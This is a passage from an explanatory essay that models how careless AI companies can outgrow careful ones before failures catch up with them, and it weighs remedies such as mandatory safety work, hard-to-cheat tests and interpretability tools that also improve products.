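which is slightly better than the careful company's. If customers and courts reacted more strongly, so that a failure cost a company three quarters of its size, the result would be 1.2 × 0.25^(1/20) ≈ 1.12, and the careful companies would do better in the long run.

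However, other companies might copy the careless ones before the long-run losses appear. About 60 per cent of the careless companies would get through the first ten rounds without a failure, growing 6.2-fold compared with 4-fold for the careful ones. Repeat studies had the same problem in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, where the most successful labs were careless ones that had escaped detection.

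Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring every company to do the safety work before it sells a product. In the example, all the companies would then grow 1.15-fold, and none would gain an advantage by skipping the work. Funders can similarly make safety tests a condition of every grant. Both measures depend on tests that are hard to cheat on, since companies would otherwise compete to pass them as cheaply as possible.

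Another possibility, suggested by Stewart and Plotkin's model, is to favour safety work that also makes research more productive. For example, tools that show why a model made a mistake could help developers correct dangerous behaviour and build better products. A company would then have a reason to keep using them even when nobody was checking. Penalties after a failure work less well for the most serious risks. If one company's mistake harmed all companies equally, the careful ones would gain no advantage from having avoided it, so selection among companies would not favour caution.
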